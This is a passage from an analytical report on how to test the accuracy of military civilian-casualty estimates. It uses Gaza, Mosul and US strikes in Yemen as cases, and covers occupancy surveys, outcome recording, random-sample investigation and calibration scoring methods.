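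Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for claims about a whole campaign. The known errors also can't be used to calculate an error rate. Reporters found these cases because so many people died, and nobody wrote about the houses that were as empty as the calculation suggested. The army could have worked out the rate itself, but 11 officers told Kingsley that its reviews rarely tried to count the civilians killed.

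+972 Magazine's sources blame the death toll mainly on the army's rules, which allowed officers to kill many civilians for a minor target. They may be right, and a better headcount would not have changed those rules. But a limit on civilian deaths does little to restrain officers if their estimate can be a small fraction of the true number.

### Why "no civilians seen" is not an estimate of zero

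To turn a report of "no civilians seen" into an estimate of how many people are present, an analyst needs to know how often observers see nobody at a building that has people in it.

Suppose half the houses in a district are occupied, with an average of 20 people in each. Most families are staying indoors, so drone crews who watch for an hour see someone at only 20 percent of the occupied houses. Out of 100 houses, the crews will report seeing nobody at the 50 empty houses and at 40 of the occupied ones. So 40 of those 90 houses, or 44 percent, have people inside. The average for the 90 houses is about nine people, though any one house probably holds either none or about 20.

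An hour of watching without seeing anyone has reduced the probability that a house is occupied from 50 to 44 percent, which is weak evidence that it is empty. If crews saw someone at 95 percent of occupied houses, an identically worded report would reduce the probability to about 5 percent. Before the Mosul strike, staff had three days of observation without a sighting, but no measured detection rate to show how strong that evidence was.

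Watching longer helps only if people eventually come out. Ten hours of video of a family hiding in an inner room may be no more informative than one hour. If crews also reported how long they had watched, analysts could apply a detection rate measured in similar conditions.

"No phones detected" is fairly good evidence that a building is empty when the network is working and people can charge their phones, but it is almost worthless during an outage. When the network is down, software should display "no data" because a zero would look like a measurement.

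### Testing estimates against surveyed buildings

To check these estimates, a tester needs buildings whose true occupancy is known. Surveyors could go door to door in a partner country, in towns that have taken in displaced people. In a war zone, soon after the fighting has moved on, they could ask residents who slept in the building on a particular night and check the answers with neighbours.

Neither group fully represents buildings behind enemy lines, which nobody can survey before a strike. People's memories can be wrong too, and a household in which everyone has died cannot answer. Still, the results would be far more useful than no measurements.

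The tester should choose buildings at random within each type and include many that analysts believe to be empty. If surveyors find nobody in 300 supposedly empty buildings, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such buildings are occupied. The sample needs to cover many neighbourhoods, because 300 houses on a few streets may all have emptied for the same reason. Analysts must record their estimates for a fixed date and hour before they see the survey results.

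A single average score could then make the wrong method look best. In the ten-building example, the tester might compare the Gaza calculation with the crude assumptions that everyone has left or that everyone has stayed.

| Estimate for each building | Average error per building, ignoring direction | People present but not counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone has left) | 20 | 200 of 200 |
| 20 (the Gaza calculation) | 32 | 160 of 200 |
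| 100 (everyone has stayed) | 80 | 0 of 200 |

Assuming that everyone has left gets the best average score because most of the buildings are empty, but it misses every person still in the area. Testers should therefore report undercounts separately from overcounts. They should also count the buildings where the estimate was below the approval limit but the true number was above it. Overcounts still matter, for the same reason as false alarms.

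Testers need to score estimates separately for day and night, and for areas with different levels of displacement. At a minimum, they could distinguish areas where most people have stayed, areas that most have left, and areas that have taken in new arrivals. A method that subtracts people who have left but doesn't add new arrivals may do well where most residents have stayed and badly where displaced families have gathered.

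The method under test should also produce a range or a set of probabilities. For each building in the example, the estimate would be an 80 percent chance that it is empty and a 20 percent chance that it holds about 100 people. The figure of 20 is the average of those possibilities, but no building holds 20 people. An approver who sees a 20 percent chance of 100 people has a reason to ask for another look at the building. A later section explains how to score these estimates.

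Surveyors can measure how quickly estimates go out of date by visiting some buildings twice, for instance at 8 p.m. and 3 a.m. If one in ten buildings that were empty on the first visit has people in it on the second, staff should not use an evening check to support a strike before dawn.

An army in the middle of a campaign could run a smaller version of this test. In Gaza, tracing the phones of a building's known residents could take more than an hour, so one or two analysts working full time might have been able to check 50 randomly chosen houses a week. Phone tracing would have missed relatives who had moved in, so some of the houses would also have needed drone surveillance. Even this check could have shown within weeks whether houses in "green" areas were really empty.

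The survey records would be dangerous if they leaked or if someone used them to find targets. The data the Israeli military left on its website included the surnames of the largest families in each block. Testers need the number of people, the time and the type of building, but they can delete names and exact addresses once they have matched each count to its estimate.

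## Recording what strikes did to civilians

Surveyors can check an estimate of how many people are present without a strike taking place. To check the whole estimate of civilian harm, an evaluator needs an outcome record for every strike, including those believed harmless, because a wrong forecast of "no casualties" will go undetected unless someone investigates what happened.

If an evaluator collects only strikes known to have killed civilians, every forecast of zero deaths in the collection will be wrong, however good the analysts were. Adding all the other strikes and counting them as harmless can make wrong forecasts of zero look right, because a blank record can mean either that investigators found no victims or that nobody investigated. The US Department of War doesn't always make clear which is the case. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military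 Operations* (2026) states in a single sentence that Central Command found no civilian casualties from the June 2025 strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites. The finding may well be right, but the sentence gives no evidence for it.

### What starts an assessment

The first step is combat assessment, in which staff follow a Joint Chiefs instruction, CJCSI 3162.02A, to judge how badly a strike damaged the target, whether the weapon worked as planned and whether to attack again. Much of the evidence is imagery, which can show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. A strike can therefore look like a complete success at this stage even if it killed civilians in the building.

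A civilian harm assessment is a separate inquiry that usually starts only when somebody reports harm. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) sets the policy for nearly all US operations that use force. As the Department of War describes the procedure, staff in a civilian harm assessment cell first look for basic facts: the date, time and place, whether anyone was hurt, and whether US forces could have been responsible. If any are missing, they try to get them from the source of the report. They then search for US operations near that place and time, and if they find none, they can recommend dropping the case.

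Otherwise, a unit not directly involved in the strike examines planning records, drone video, news reports, social media and material from aid groups. It may also interview witnesses. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* quotes Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA objecting that the policy calls for interviews only "to the extent reasonably practical".

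The assessors then decide whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. That standard suits a commander deciding whether to acknowledge harm, but it is less suitable for scoring forecasts. If the evidence in each of ten cases makes harm 40 percent likely, the assessors would record no harmful strikes, although on average four of the ten would be harmful. At 60 percent, they would record all ten as harmful, and about four of those records would be wrong. Assessors could avoid this problem with little extra work by recording the probability next to the verdict.

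Commands can act on reports from their own aircrews and ground units, but recent cases have come mostly from outside sources. Africa Command dealt with six reports of civilian harm in 2025, two from its public web portal and four from open sources. Central Command's 15 open cases from Yemen all began with reports from non-governmental organisations. The assessment of a strike therefore depends heavily on someone on the ground surviving, having a phone signal and reaching an organisation that will pass the report on.

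What gets recorded also depends on how many people are available to read the reports. An unnamed official told The Intercept that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon's components had also ended funding for the platform meant to manage civilian harm data. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. According to The Intercept, Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm on every day from 28 February to the ceasefire on 8 April. Cooper's figure is a count of open investigations and provides almost no evidence of how many strikes harmed civilians.

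Records can also change years later. The Department of War added eight deaths and 14 injuries from a January 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, to its latest annual report. It also added one death from an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, where Africa Command had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, the command re-examined the strike footage with newer methods, did more interviews and concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage male. An evaluator who scored estimates for these two operations in 2019 would have used the wrong casualty counts, so each record needs a date, and old scores need to be recalculated when the records change.

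### Five counts of one campaign

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, US forces bombed Houthi-held Yemen in Operation Rough Rider. All 153 civilian deaths in the Pentagon's total for 2025 occurred in this campaign. Several other organisations have counted the dead independently. For *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), staff from the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights visited several strike sites and interviewed 59 people. They also analysed weapon remnants and collected death certificates (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

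Middle East Eye (2025) reported the count for the campaign from Airwars, which works remotely from open sources. The Yemen Data Project keeps a separate tally of strikes and casualties. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives the figures from ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts worldwide.

| Source | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | US strikes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | Not given |
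| Mwatana for Human Rights | 208 | 341 | Not given |
| Airwars, in Middle East Eye | At least 224 | Not given | Not given |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | 339 |
| ACLED, in Yeni Yemen | 131 | Not given | 461 |

The Pentagon's figure is about two-thirds of Airwars' but higher than ACLED's, so independent counts are not always higher than the Pentagon's. ACLED counted 515 dead and classed 384 of them as Houthi fighters. Part of the disagreement may be about who was a civilian rather than how many people died.

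For validation, the bigger gap is in the number of harmful strikes. The Pentagon has confirmed three. Mwatana for Human Rights documented 46 incidents with civilian casualties between December 2023 and May 2025. That period includes an earlier operation, but nearly all the deaths came from Rough Rider. Of the Pentagon's three strikes, one killed 80 people at the port of Ras Isa and another killed 68 at a detention centre for migrants in Saada. An evaluator who used only the official record would learn something about rare strikes that kill dozens, but almost nothing about strikes that kill a few people at a time. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen*, for instance, reports that a strike on 27 April killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children, in four homes in the Thaqban area. That strike is not among the three, though it may be one of the 15 open cases, which the Pentagon does not identify.

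The Pentagon's annual report also contains a clerical error. Its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured at Saada, but the text below reverses the numbers. The table is probably right, because Airwars also lists 68 killed and at least 47 injured, out of 115 people thought to be in the building. If the text were right, the Pentagon's total for the year would fall from 153 deaths to 132.

Organisations also disagree on the total number of strikes, which changes the rate of harm. Three harmful strikes are 0.9 percent of the Yemen Data Project's 339 strikes and 0.7 percent of ACLED's 461. If all 15 open cases also turned out to be harmful, the rates would be 5.3 and 3.9 percent. The counts for the previous campaign differ even more. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites 930 US airstrikes from December 2023 to January 2025, while the Yemen Data Project counts fewer than 339 for the joint US-British operation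 of 2024. One organisation may be counting bombs and another whole attacks. An evaluator should count strikes in the same unit the approver used, so that each estimate has exactly one outcome record.

Official and independent counts have differed by much more in the past. Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* found that US actions in Yemen from 2017 to 2020 had probably killed at least 86 civilians, while the Pentagon had admitted to 12 at most. In 2021 the New York Times published the Pentagon's assessments of alleged harm in earlier air campaigns as the "Civilian Casualty Files". InterAction (2022), an alliance of aid groups, and nine other organisations then asked the Pentagon to review cases it might have wrongly dismissed, and to use survivor interviews and site visits.

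### How each method goes wrong

Every way of counting can err in both directions.

| Method | Why the count may be too low | Why the count may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| Military assessment from video, imagery and planning records | Nobody reports the harm; victims die out of the camera's view; staff class civilians as fighters | Staff accept a false report or match it to the wrong strike |
| Remote search of local news and social media | No phone network, no local press, or witnesses afraid to post | Many posts repeat one false claim; families or officials describe fighters as civilians |
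| Site visits and interviews | Investigators reach only some sites; entire households are dead or have fled | Witnesses blame the wrong air force; one victim appears under two spellings |

The Pentagon's three completed Yemen assessments used intelligence, imagery and open sources. The units involved didn't visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested. They did have access to the strike records, which outsiders don't have. Mwatana, for example, had witness accounts but no footage from the bombs' cameras.

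Airwars grades each case by the strength of its evidence. Its *Civilian Casualties* classes a case as "Fair" if "two or more credible sources" report it and a warring party was probably or certainly active nearby, and as "Contested" if, for example, there are competing claims about who was responsible. In Airwars' data on Yemen since 2009, cases that are Fair or confirmed by US forces add up to 443 to 642 deaths. Including the weak and contested cases raises the range to 542 to 828. An evaluator can score AI estimates against both ranges and see whether the conclusion changes.

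Two sources are not always independent, however. When a strike reportedly injured three people in the Asr area of Sanaa on 2 May 2025, every source Airwars found was quoting the Houthi-run health ministry. Such reports amount to one source, no matter how many there are. Better pairs would be a hospital register and a neighbour's account, or a drone recording and a list of burials.

Because strikes rarely harm civilians, even a few false cases can substantially raise the apparent rate of harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 strikes harmed civilians and investigators record all of them, but also wrongly attribute harm to 1 percent of the other 980. That adds about ten false cases and raises the apparent rate from 2 to 3 percent. An incident in Sanaa on 5 May 2025, which injured at least 14 people, shows how harm could be wrongly attributed to a strike. Most sources blamed the United States, but one blamed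 a failed Houthi missile.

### When harmful strikes go unrecorded

In practice, missing cases are probably the larger problem. Suppose 1,000 strikes each have an estimated 2 percent chance of killing a civilian, and the military later records 20 of them as harmful. The estimates appear accurate, since 2 percent of 1,000 is 20. But if the military records only one harmful strike in four, 80 strikes killed civilians, and the true rate was 8 percent, four times the estimate.

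The same arithmetic can make a new AI tool appear to reduce civilian harm. Suppose a command introduces the tool in the same year that it cuts its assessment staff, and the command goes from recording half of all harmful strikes to recording a quarter. Recorded harm halves even if the strikes are as dangerous as before. Anyone comparing two periods needs to know how hard the military looked for victims in each.

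The recording rate varies from place to place, so an evaluator cannot correct the recorded counts by multiplying them all by four, as they could if they knew the rate was one in four everywhere. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, analysts forecast a lower risk in a city than in an area that investigators cannot reach.

| Place | Strikes | Forecast | Recorded as harmful | Actually harmful |
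|---|---|---|---|---|
| City with working hospitals and phones | 500 | 1% | 15 (3%) | 20 (4%) |
| Area that investigators cannot reach | 500 | 3% | 5 (1%) | 60 (12%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 2% | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |

The analysts were right that the second area was three times as dangerous, but the recorded outcomes make it look as if they had the two areas exactly reversed. If developers adjusted their software to fit these records, it would produce lower estimates for the area where strikes kill civilians more often.

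Rubble is one reason for the unevenness. If a strike leaves two bodies on the pavement outside a shop, investigators can have a nearly complete count within an hour. When a block of flats collapses, people may lie under it for months, and in a town without excavators they may never be recovered. At Mosul, 36 people reportedly connected to the house were still missing when the investigation ended. Early counts will therefore tend to be too low for the strikes that brought down the largest buildings.

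Disputes over who was a civilian cause a different error. The Pentagon and U.S. Africa Command leave people out of their civilian casualty counts if they lost their legal protection by joining the fighting. This follows the law, but somebody has to decide who had joined the fighting, often using the same intelligence that led to the strike. If that intelligence was wrong, the mistake can carry over into the outcome record and make the original estimate look accurate. In 2025, US forces killed more than 120 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and the Pentagon counted none of them as civilians. But according to The Intercept, a senior Joint Staff officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

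An outcome record should therefore keep the number of dead separate from the judgement about who they were, and include a category for people whose status is unknown. The evaluator can then score the estimate twice, counting the unknowns first as fighters and then as civilians. If the estimate looks accurate only when they are counted as fighters, its accuracy depends on the military's own labels. The record should also list deaths and injuries separately. Formal estimates have counted both as casualties, so an estimate for Rough Rider should be compared with the Pentagon's total of 396 deaths and injuries, not its count of 153 deaths.

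### Investigating a random sample

A military is unlikely to investigate thousands of strikes in depth, but it can keep a short record of each one and choose some at random for a full investigation. It has to choose them from the log of weapons released, because a sample of complaints would leave out every strike that nobody complained about.

In the example of 1,000 strikes, investigators could pick 100 of the 980 with no recorded harm. Suppose they find that six of the 100 killed civilians. Six percent of 980 is about 59, which together with the 20 known cases makes about 79 harmful strikes, or 8 percent. With a sample of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 14 percent, but it is enough to reject the forecast of 2 percent.

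Confirming a good forecast takes more work than rejecting a bad one. If the investigators had found no harm in any of the 100 strikes, about 29 of the 980 could still have been harmful, and the total could have been more than double the forecast. If they had investigated 300 strikes and found no harm, that number would have dropped to about ten.

Investigators should sample a larger share of strikes where they expect the records to be worst, such as where buildings collapsed or there is no phone network. If they examine one in five strikes in cities and one in 20 elsewhere, they should count each harmful strike they find as five in cities and as 20 elsewhere. Because strikes in cities are more dangerous to civilians, leaving out these weights would overstate the share of all strikes that caused harm.

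Investigators will be unable to reach some sites. If they can examine only 70 of the 100 sampled strikes and find civilian harm in four, the honest result is a range from 4 percent of the sample, if none of the other 30 harmed civilians, to 34 percent, if all of them did. Replacing an unreachable site with an easier one nearby would hide this uncertainty. A wide range is also a good reason to pay local organisations to interview witnesses by phone or visit later. Witnesses may be safer and more candid talking to these organisations than to the force that carried out the strike.

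Investigators need to review each sampled strike again after perhaps six months or a year, when families have returned and crews have cleared more of the rubble. For a full investigation, two independent sources should support the number of dead. If there is only one source, investigators can still record the number but mark it as less certain.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Where sampling is impossible, the overlap between two lists of cases gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

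Suppose the military lists 20 harmful strikes and a monitoring group lists 40, and ten are on both lists. The military has found ten of the group's 40, or one in four. If it finds one in four of all harmful strikes, its own 20 cases imply a total of 80:

Estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

The two lists contain 50 different strikes between them, so about 30 are on neither.

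This works only if being on one list doesn't make a strike more likely to be on the other, and that is rarely true for civilian harm. A strike that kills 80 people at a port will be on every list. The military also opens cases because monitoring groups report them, as with the 15 from Yemen. If such reports raised the overlap from ten to 16, the estimate would fall to 50, which would be much too low. Missed matches raise the estimate. The lists may have different spellings for a village, or different dates for a strike near midnight. Missing two of the ten true matches would raise the estimate to 100.

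The Pentagon's official record for Rough Rider is too short for this method. If all three strikes in that record are also on Airwars' list, as the Saada strike is, the formula gives a total equal to the length of Airwars' list, implying that Airwars missed nothing. Three famous strikes can't support that conclusion. With longer lists, an analyst could estimate totals separately for large and small incidents and for each region, then check them against a random sample in places investigators can reach. It would also help to use the military's list as it stood before any outside reports arrived.

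### Hiding the estimate from the assessors

Assessors who know that the estimate was zero civilian deaths may search less thoroughly for bodies, or may accept doubtful evidence that the dead were fighters, as officials did with the fireball at Kabul. The Pentagon requires that assessors not have been directly involved in the strike. This makes them less tempted to protect themselves, but they can still read the planning file and adopt its assumptions.

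A better arrangement would give one team the strike's time, coordinates and weapon type, which it needs to find the right crater and rule out other attacks. The team would not see the casualty estimate, the approval level or the name of the supposed target. It would record the minimum and maximum number of people killed and injured, and what the evidence shows about each person. Someone else would open the targeting file and compare it with the team's record only after that record is locked.

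Whether a man was a civilian or a fighter is the hardest thing to judge without the intelligence file, because the file may contain the best evidence that he was a fighter. The first team should therefore make its own judgement before a second team sees the intelligence, and the record should keep both teams' judgements. If the second team reclassifies many civilians as fighters but almost never the reverse, an auditor should read those cases first.

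## Measuring whether the estimates are calibrated

In a 2010 study for the Joint Staff, Larry Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard University called for real-world data to validate the tools and procedures that US forces use to estimate collateral damage. Lewis repeated the call in a March 2018 Just Security article with the legal scholar Ryan Goodman. They wrote that the formal process, though rigorous, had "never been calibrated with real world data", and proposed comparing past estimates with what happened to find the kinds of strike for which the estimates are too high or too low.

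The 2018 article, which Defense Daily calls a study, is a short piece that does not explain how its authors knew that nobody had done the comparison. Lewis was well placed to know because he had spent years analysing civilian casualties for the Joint Staff. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily in 2021 that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon compare predicted with actual deaths.

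The Pentagon's reply mentioned no such comparison either. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said that it is generally not practical to isolate the effect of one tool, because civilian casualties depend on the enemy's conduct, the circumstances and many other precautions. That is a fair objection to measuring whether the DCiDE software *reduces* casualties, since researchers would need to know what would have happened without it. Calibration is easier to measure because it requires only the estimates and the outcomes, and Lewis replied that measuring it was practical and necessary.

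Lewis blamed the inaction on a lack of dedicated money and of any office responsible for the work. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, had already said that nobody was responsible for the issue across all US operations. It also cites the practical obstacle that reliable casualty figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

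### What has been published since

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison since 2018, although classified work may exist. The Pentagon completed an official review of civilian casualties in April 2018, but it dealt mainly with guidance, reporting, investigations and responses to harm. According to Just Security, the review expressly did not try to explain why casualties had risen between 2015 and 2017. It suggested review boards that would give feedback to pilots and analysts, which could help individuals learn but would not measure the accuracy of the method.

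The publicly available statistic closest to a calibration result comes from *Guest Post*, a 2011 article by Gregory McNeal for the website Lawfare. McNeal reported that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 percent of Central Command's pre-planned operations that followed the method. Failures of positive identification caused 70 percent of those incidents, and weapons malfunctions caused 22 percent. A commander had knowingly accepted the casualties in only 8 percent.

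These figures suggest that harm was rare in planned operations and usually unexpected. They do not show whether the estimates were calibrated, because McNeal does not compare them with the forecasts. A rate of 1 percent would be reassuring if analysts had forecast 2 percent and worrying if they had forecast 0.1 percent. The rate also leaves out any harm that nobody recorded. In a summary of *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, McNeal cites this rate alongside the method's 10 percent threshold for serious wounds. But the threshold applies to one person and the rate to whole operations, so one cannot confirm the other.

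The Pentagon recalibrates its weapons data. DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2022 that new data had reduced the error margins in the tables of collateral effects radii. By 2025, according to DOT&E, a database called the Joint Battle Damage Assessment Repository was collecting mission reports, weapons calculations and drone video from Central Command and Africa Command. One stated purpose is to validate the tools that predict weapons effects. A planned link would give each strike an identification number that other targeting software could use. An evaluator could use that number to match each casualty estimate to a record of the outcome, but DOT&E does not describe comparing the estimates with the number of civilians harmed.

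Article 36, a British disarmament group, notes in *Casualty Tracking and the Political Declaration on EWIPA* (2022) that the methods of NATO states other than the US lack the same feedback. Britain uses an adapted version of the US method. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) found that the ministry had no central register of harm or allegations, and that many staff took the absence of credible allegations as evidence that the system worked. The ministry keeps its strike data for long periods, so researchers could check a sample of old estimates.

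### Scoring the probability of harm

Suppose analysts estimated the probability of civilian harm for each of 1,000 strikes, and investigators later established which strikes harmed civilians. An evaluator can group the strikes by forecast probability and compare the forecasts in each group with how often its strikes harmed civilians.

| Forecast | Strikes | Harmful strikes expected | Harmful strikes observed | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
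|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 15 | 3% | 2–5% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 40 | 10% | 7–13% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 13–29% |
| All | 1,000 | 45 | 75 | 7.5% | 6–9% |

The analysts expected 45 harmful strikes, but there were 75. The forecasts of 20 percent were right on this evidence, while the lower forecasts were too low by a factor of two or three. This pattern is dangerous because the strikes that looked safest would have received the least scrutiny.

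Expected calibration error summarises the gaps in one number. For each group, the evaluator takes the difference between the average forecast and the observed rate, ignoring its sign, and weights it by the group's share of all strikes:

Expected calibration error = Σ (strikes in group ÷ all strikes) × |observed rate − average forecast|

The average gap between forecast and observed rates, weighted by group size, is (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) + (0.1 × 0), or 3 percentage points. That is two-thirds of the average forecast, which was 4.5 percent. The result depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and chance alone will make it greater than zero even for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

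To be useful, forecasts also need discrimination, which means giving harmful strikes higher probabilities of harm than harmless ones. An analyst who gave every one of these strikes a 7.5 percent chance of harm would have a calibration error of zero, but could not tell an approver which strike to worry about. An evaluator can measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful strike had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The forecasts in the table score 0.69, while the flat 7.5 percent forecast scores 0.5.

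The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the strike harmed a civilian and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. The forecasts in the table score 0.0678, and the flat 7.5 percent forecast scores 0.0694. Forecasts of 3, 10 and 20 percent would have scored 0.0666, so failing to anticipate 30 harmful strikes worsened the score by only 0.0012. When harm is rare, most of the Brier score comes from the unpredictability of individual strikes, and a serious underestimate can change only the third decimal place. An evaluator should publish the full table alongside any single score.

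The existing US method does not give these probabilities, but an evaluator can still test whether its labels discriminate, for example by checking whether strikes rated "low" at level 1 harm civilians less often than those rated "low" at level 4. To test calibration, either analysts would have to write down a probability before each strike, or the evaluator would have to work out the rate of harm for each label in one set of strikes and use it as the forecast for a later set.

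### Scoring casualty counts

An approver also needs to know how many people may be harmed. An analyst can express this as an interval, such as "a 90 percent chance of between 0 and 12 casualties". The evaluator measures coverage, the share of strikes whose outcome falls inside the interval. If the analyst's 90 percent intervals contain only 70 percent of the outcomes, they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

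Coverage on its own is easy to achieve, since an interval of 0 to 10,000 would almost always be right. The interval score therefore adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss. For a 95 percent interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. (In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval.)

An analyst can also give a probability for every possible number, and an evaluator can use the ranked probability score to assess this full forecast:

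Ranked probability score = Σ (F(k) − I(k))², summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on

F(k) is the forecast probability that the count will be *k* or lower. I(k) is 1 if the actual count was *k* or lower, and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold. Like the Brier score, it is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

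The ten buildings from the Gaza example show why that matters. Eight were empty and two held 100 people each.

| Forecast for each building | Score if empty | Score if 100 are inside | Average for the ten buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Exactly 20 | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 80% chance of 0, 20% chance of 100 | 4 | 64 | 16 |

The score for a single-number forecast is the size of its error, so "everyone has left" again scores better than the other two single numbers. The forecast that assigns probabilities to both possibilities scores better than all three. An analyst who must give one number therefore has an incentive to choose zero, but allowing probabilities creates an incentive to report the risk that 100 people are still there.

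### Rare strikes that kill dozens

Averages can hide most of the danger when a few strikes cause most of the deaths. In the Department of War's record of the 2025 campaign in Yemen, two of the three harmful strikes, on the port and the detention centre, account for 148 of the 153 deaths.

If the Yemen Data Project's count of 339 strikes is right, the official average was about 0.45 deaths per strike. A forecast of 0.45 for every strike would have matched the total exactly but given no indication that the strikes on the port and the detention centre were more dangerous than the rest. The average would have been 0.22 without the port strike, so that strike alone could determine whether the same set of estimates looked accurate or far too low.

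Coverage is no better at revealing the problem. Suppose an analyst had given every strike a 95 percent interval of 0 to 1 deaths. On the official record, the interval would have been right for 336 of 339 strikes, or 99 percent, but wrong for all three strikes that killed anyone. The analysts' actual estimates are not public, and the analysts may have anticipated some of these deaths.

The interval score does reward knowing which strikes are dangerous. The blanket interval of 0 to 1 scores about 19 per strike because its three misses are large. An interval of 0 to 80 for every strike would cover all the outcomes but score 80, because nearly every interval would be far too wide. If the analyst could pick out 20 strikes that included the two worst, give those an interval of 0 to 100 and leave the rest at 0 to 1, the score would fall to about 7.

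Evaluators should also ask for separate probabilities that a strike will kill at least one civilian, at least 10 and at least 50, and make a calibration table for each. The table for at least 50 deaths will contain few events, perhaps too few for a firm conclusion, but it will show readers how little evidence there is. Evaluators should investigate each strike that kills far more civilians than its stated upper limit, even if the average score is good.

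### Approved strikes are a biased sample

An evaluator normally sees outcomes only for the targets that commanders approved. If commanders approve targets with low estimates, the approved targets will include a disproportionate share of the estimates that were low by mistake.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed targets, each strike on 500 of them would kill one civilian, and each strike on the other 500 would kill six. Analysts mistake a fifth of each group for the other.

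| Estimate | Would kill 1 | Would kill 6 | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approved) | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 (rejected) | 100 | 400 | 5 |
| All targets | 500 | 500 | 3.5 |

Across all 1,000 targets, the estimates and the outcomes both average 3.5 civilian deaths, so the analysts have no overall bias towards low numbers. But the commander approves only the 500 targets with an estimate of 1, and those strikes kill an average of two civilians each, twice as many as the analysts forecast.

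Estimates can therefore be right on average over all targets and still be wrong at particular values. In this example, the actual average is 2 when the estimate is 1, and 5 when the estimate is 6. If analysts reported 2 and 5 instead, the approved strikes would match their estimates. Evaluators should check calibration at each estimated value, particularly just below the approval limit, and not rely on the overall average.

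The size of this effect depends on the approval rules. McNeal writes that in Iraq around 2005, planned strikes went to the Secretary of Defense or higher if they were expected to cause 30 or more civilian casualties. In Afghanistan around 2010, a single expected casualty was enough. Under the Iraqi limit, lower-level commanders could have approved all 1,000 targets in the example, and the analysts' estimates would have looked perfect. If commanders could have approved only the targets with an estimate of 1, the same analysts would have seemed to underestimate by half. Comparing the two wars without allowing for their different limits would wrongly suggest that the analysts had become worse.

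Planning creates a similar bias before anyone makes a decision. Staff try different weapons and aimpoints until the estimate is acceptable, as the method intends. Suppose that three aimpoints would each cause four casualties, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6. A planner who picks the aimpoint with the lowest estimate will report about 2.7 casualties on average. The search is still worthwhile because one aimpoint often really is safer, but part of the apparent improvement is luck. A second analyst could re-estimate the chosen option without seeing the earlier figures.

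Rejected targets are harder to study because evaluators cannot attack a random sample of them to learn whether the estimates were too high. Investigators can sometimes check part of an estimate, for instance by finding out later how many people were in a building that commanders decided not to attack. Analysts should keep the estimates for rejected targets and discarded aimpoints, because without them an evaluator cannot tell how strong the selection was.

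### How many strikes are enough

A few strikes without harm are weak evidence that the rate of harm is low. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no harm in *n* independent strikes is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For 300 strikes and a rate of 1 percent, that is about 5 percent. So if investigators find no harm in 300 strikes, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 strikes without harm.

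Telling two low rates apart also takes many cases. If analysts forecast 1 percent and the true rate is 2 percent, an evaluator would need about 900 strikes for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference with a standard one-sided test. In the table of 1,000 strikes, the observed rate in the group forecast at 20 percent matched the forecast exactly, but the group had only 100 strikes, so its true rate could plausibly have been from 13 to 29 percent.

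These calculations assume that each strike provides independent evidence, which is often untrue. Strikes in the same week may rely on the same population table, software version and mistaken belief that a district is empty. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of strikes in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between strikes in the same cluster. If the 300 strikes fell into clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about 158 independent strikes, and the upper limit would rise from 1 to 1.9 percent.

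Large air campaigns produce enough cases: DOT&E counts about 3,600 uses of weapons in three recent US operations. Investigated outcomes are scarce, however, and strikes without a reliable outcome record add nothing to the sample. Smaller campaigns may have to combine several years of data. In the meantime, evaluators can publish the range of rates that the evidence allows and stop describing a system as "validated" merely because nobody has reported a failure.

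### Recalibrating the estimates

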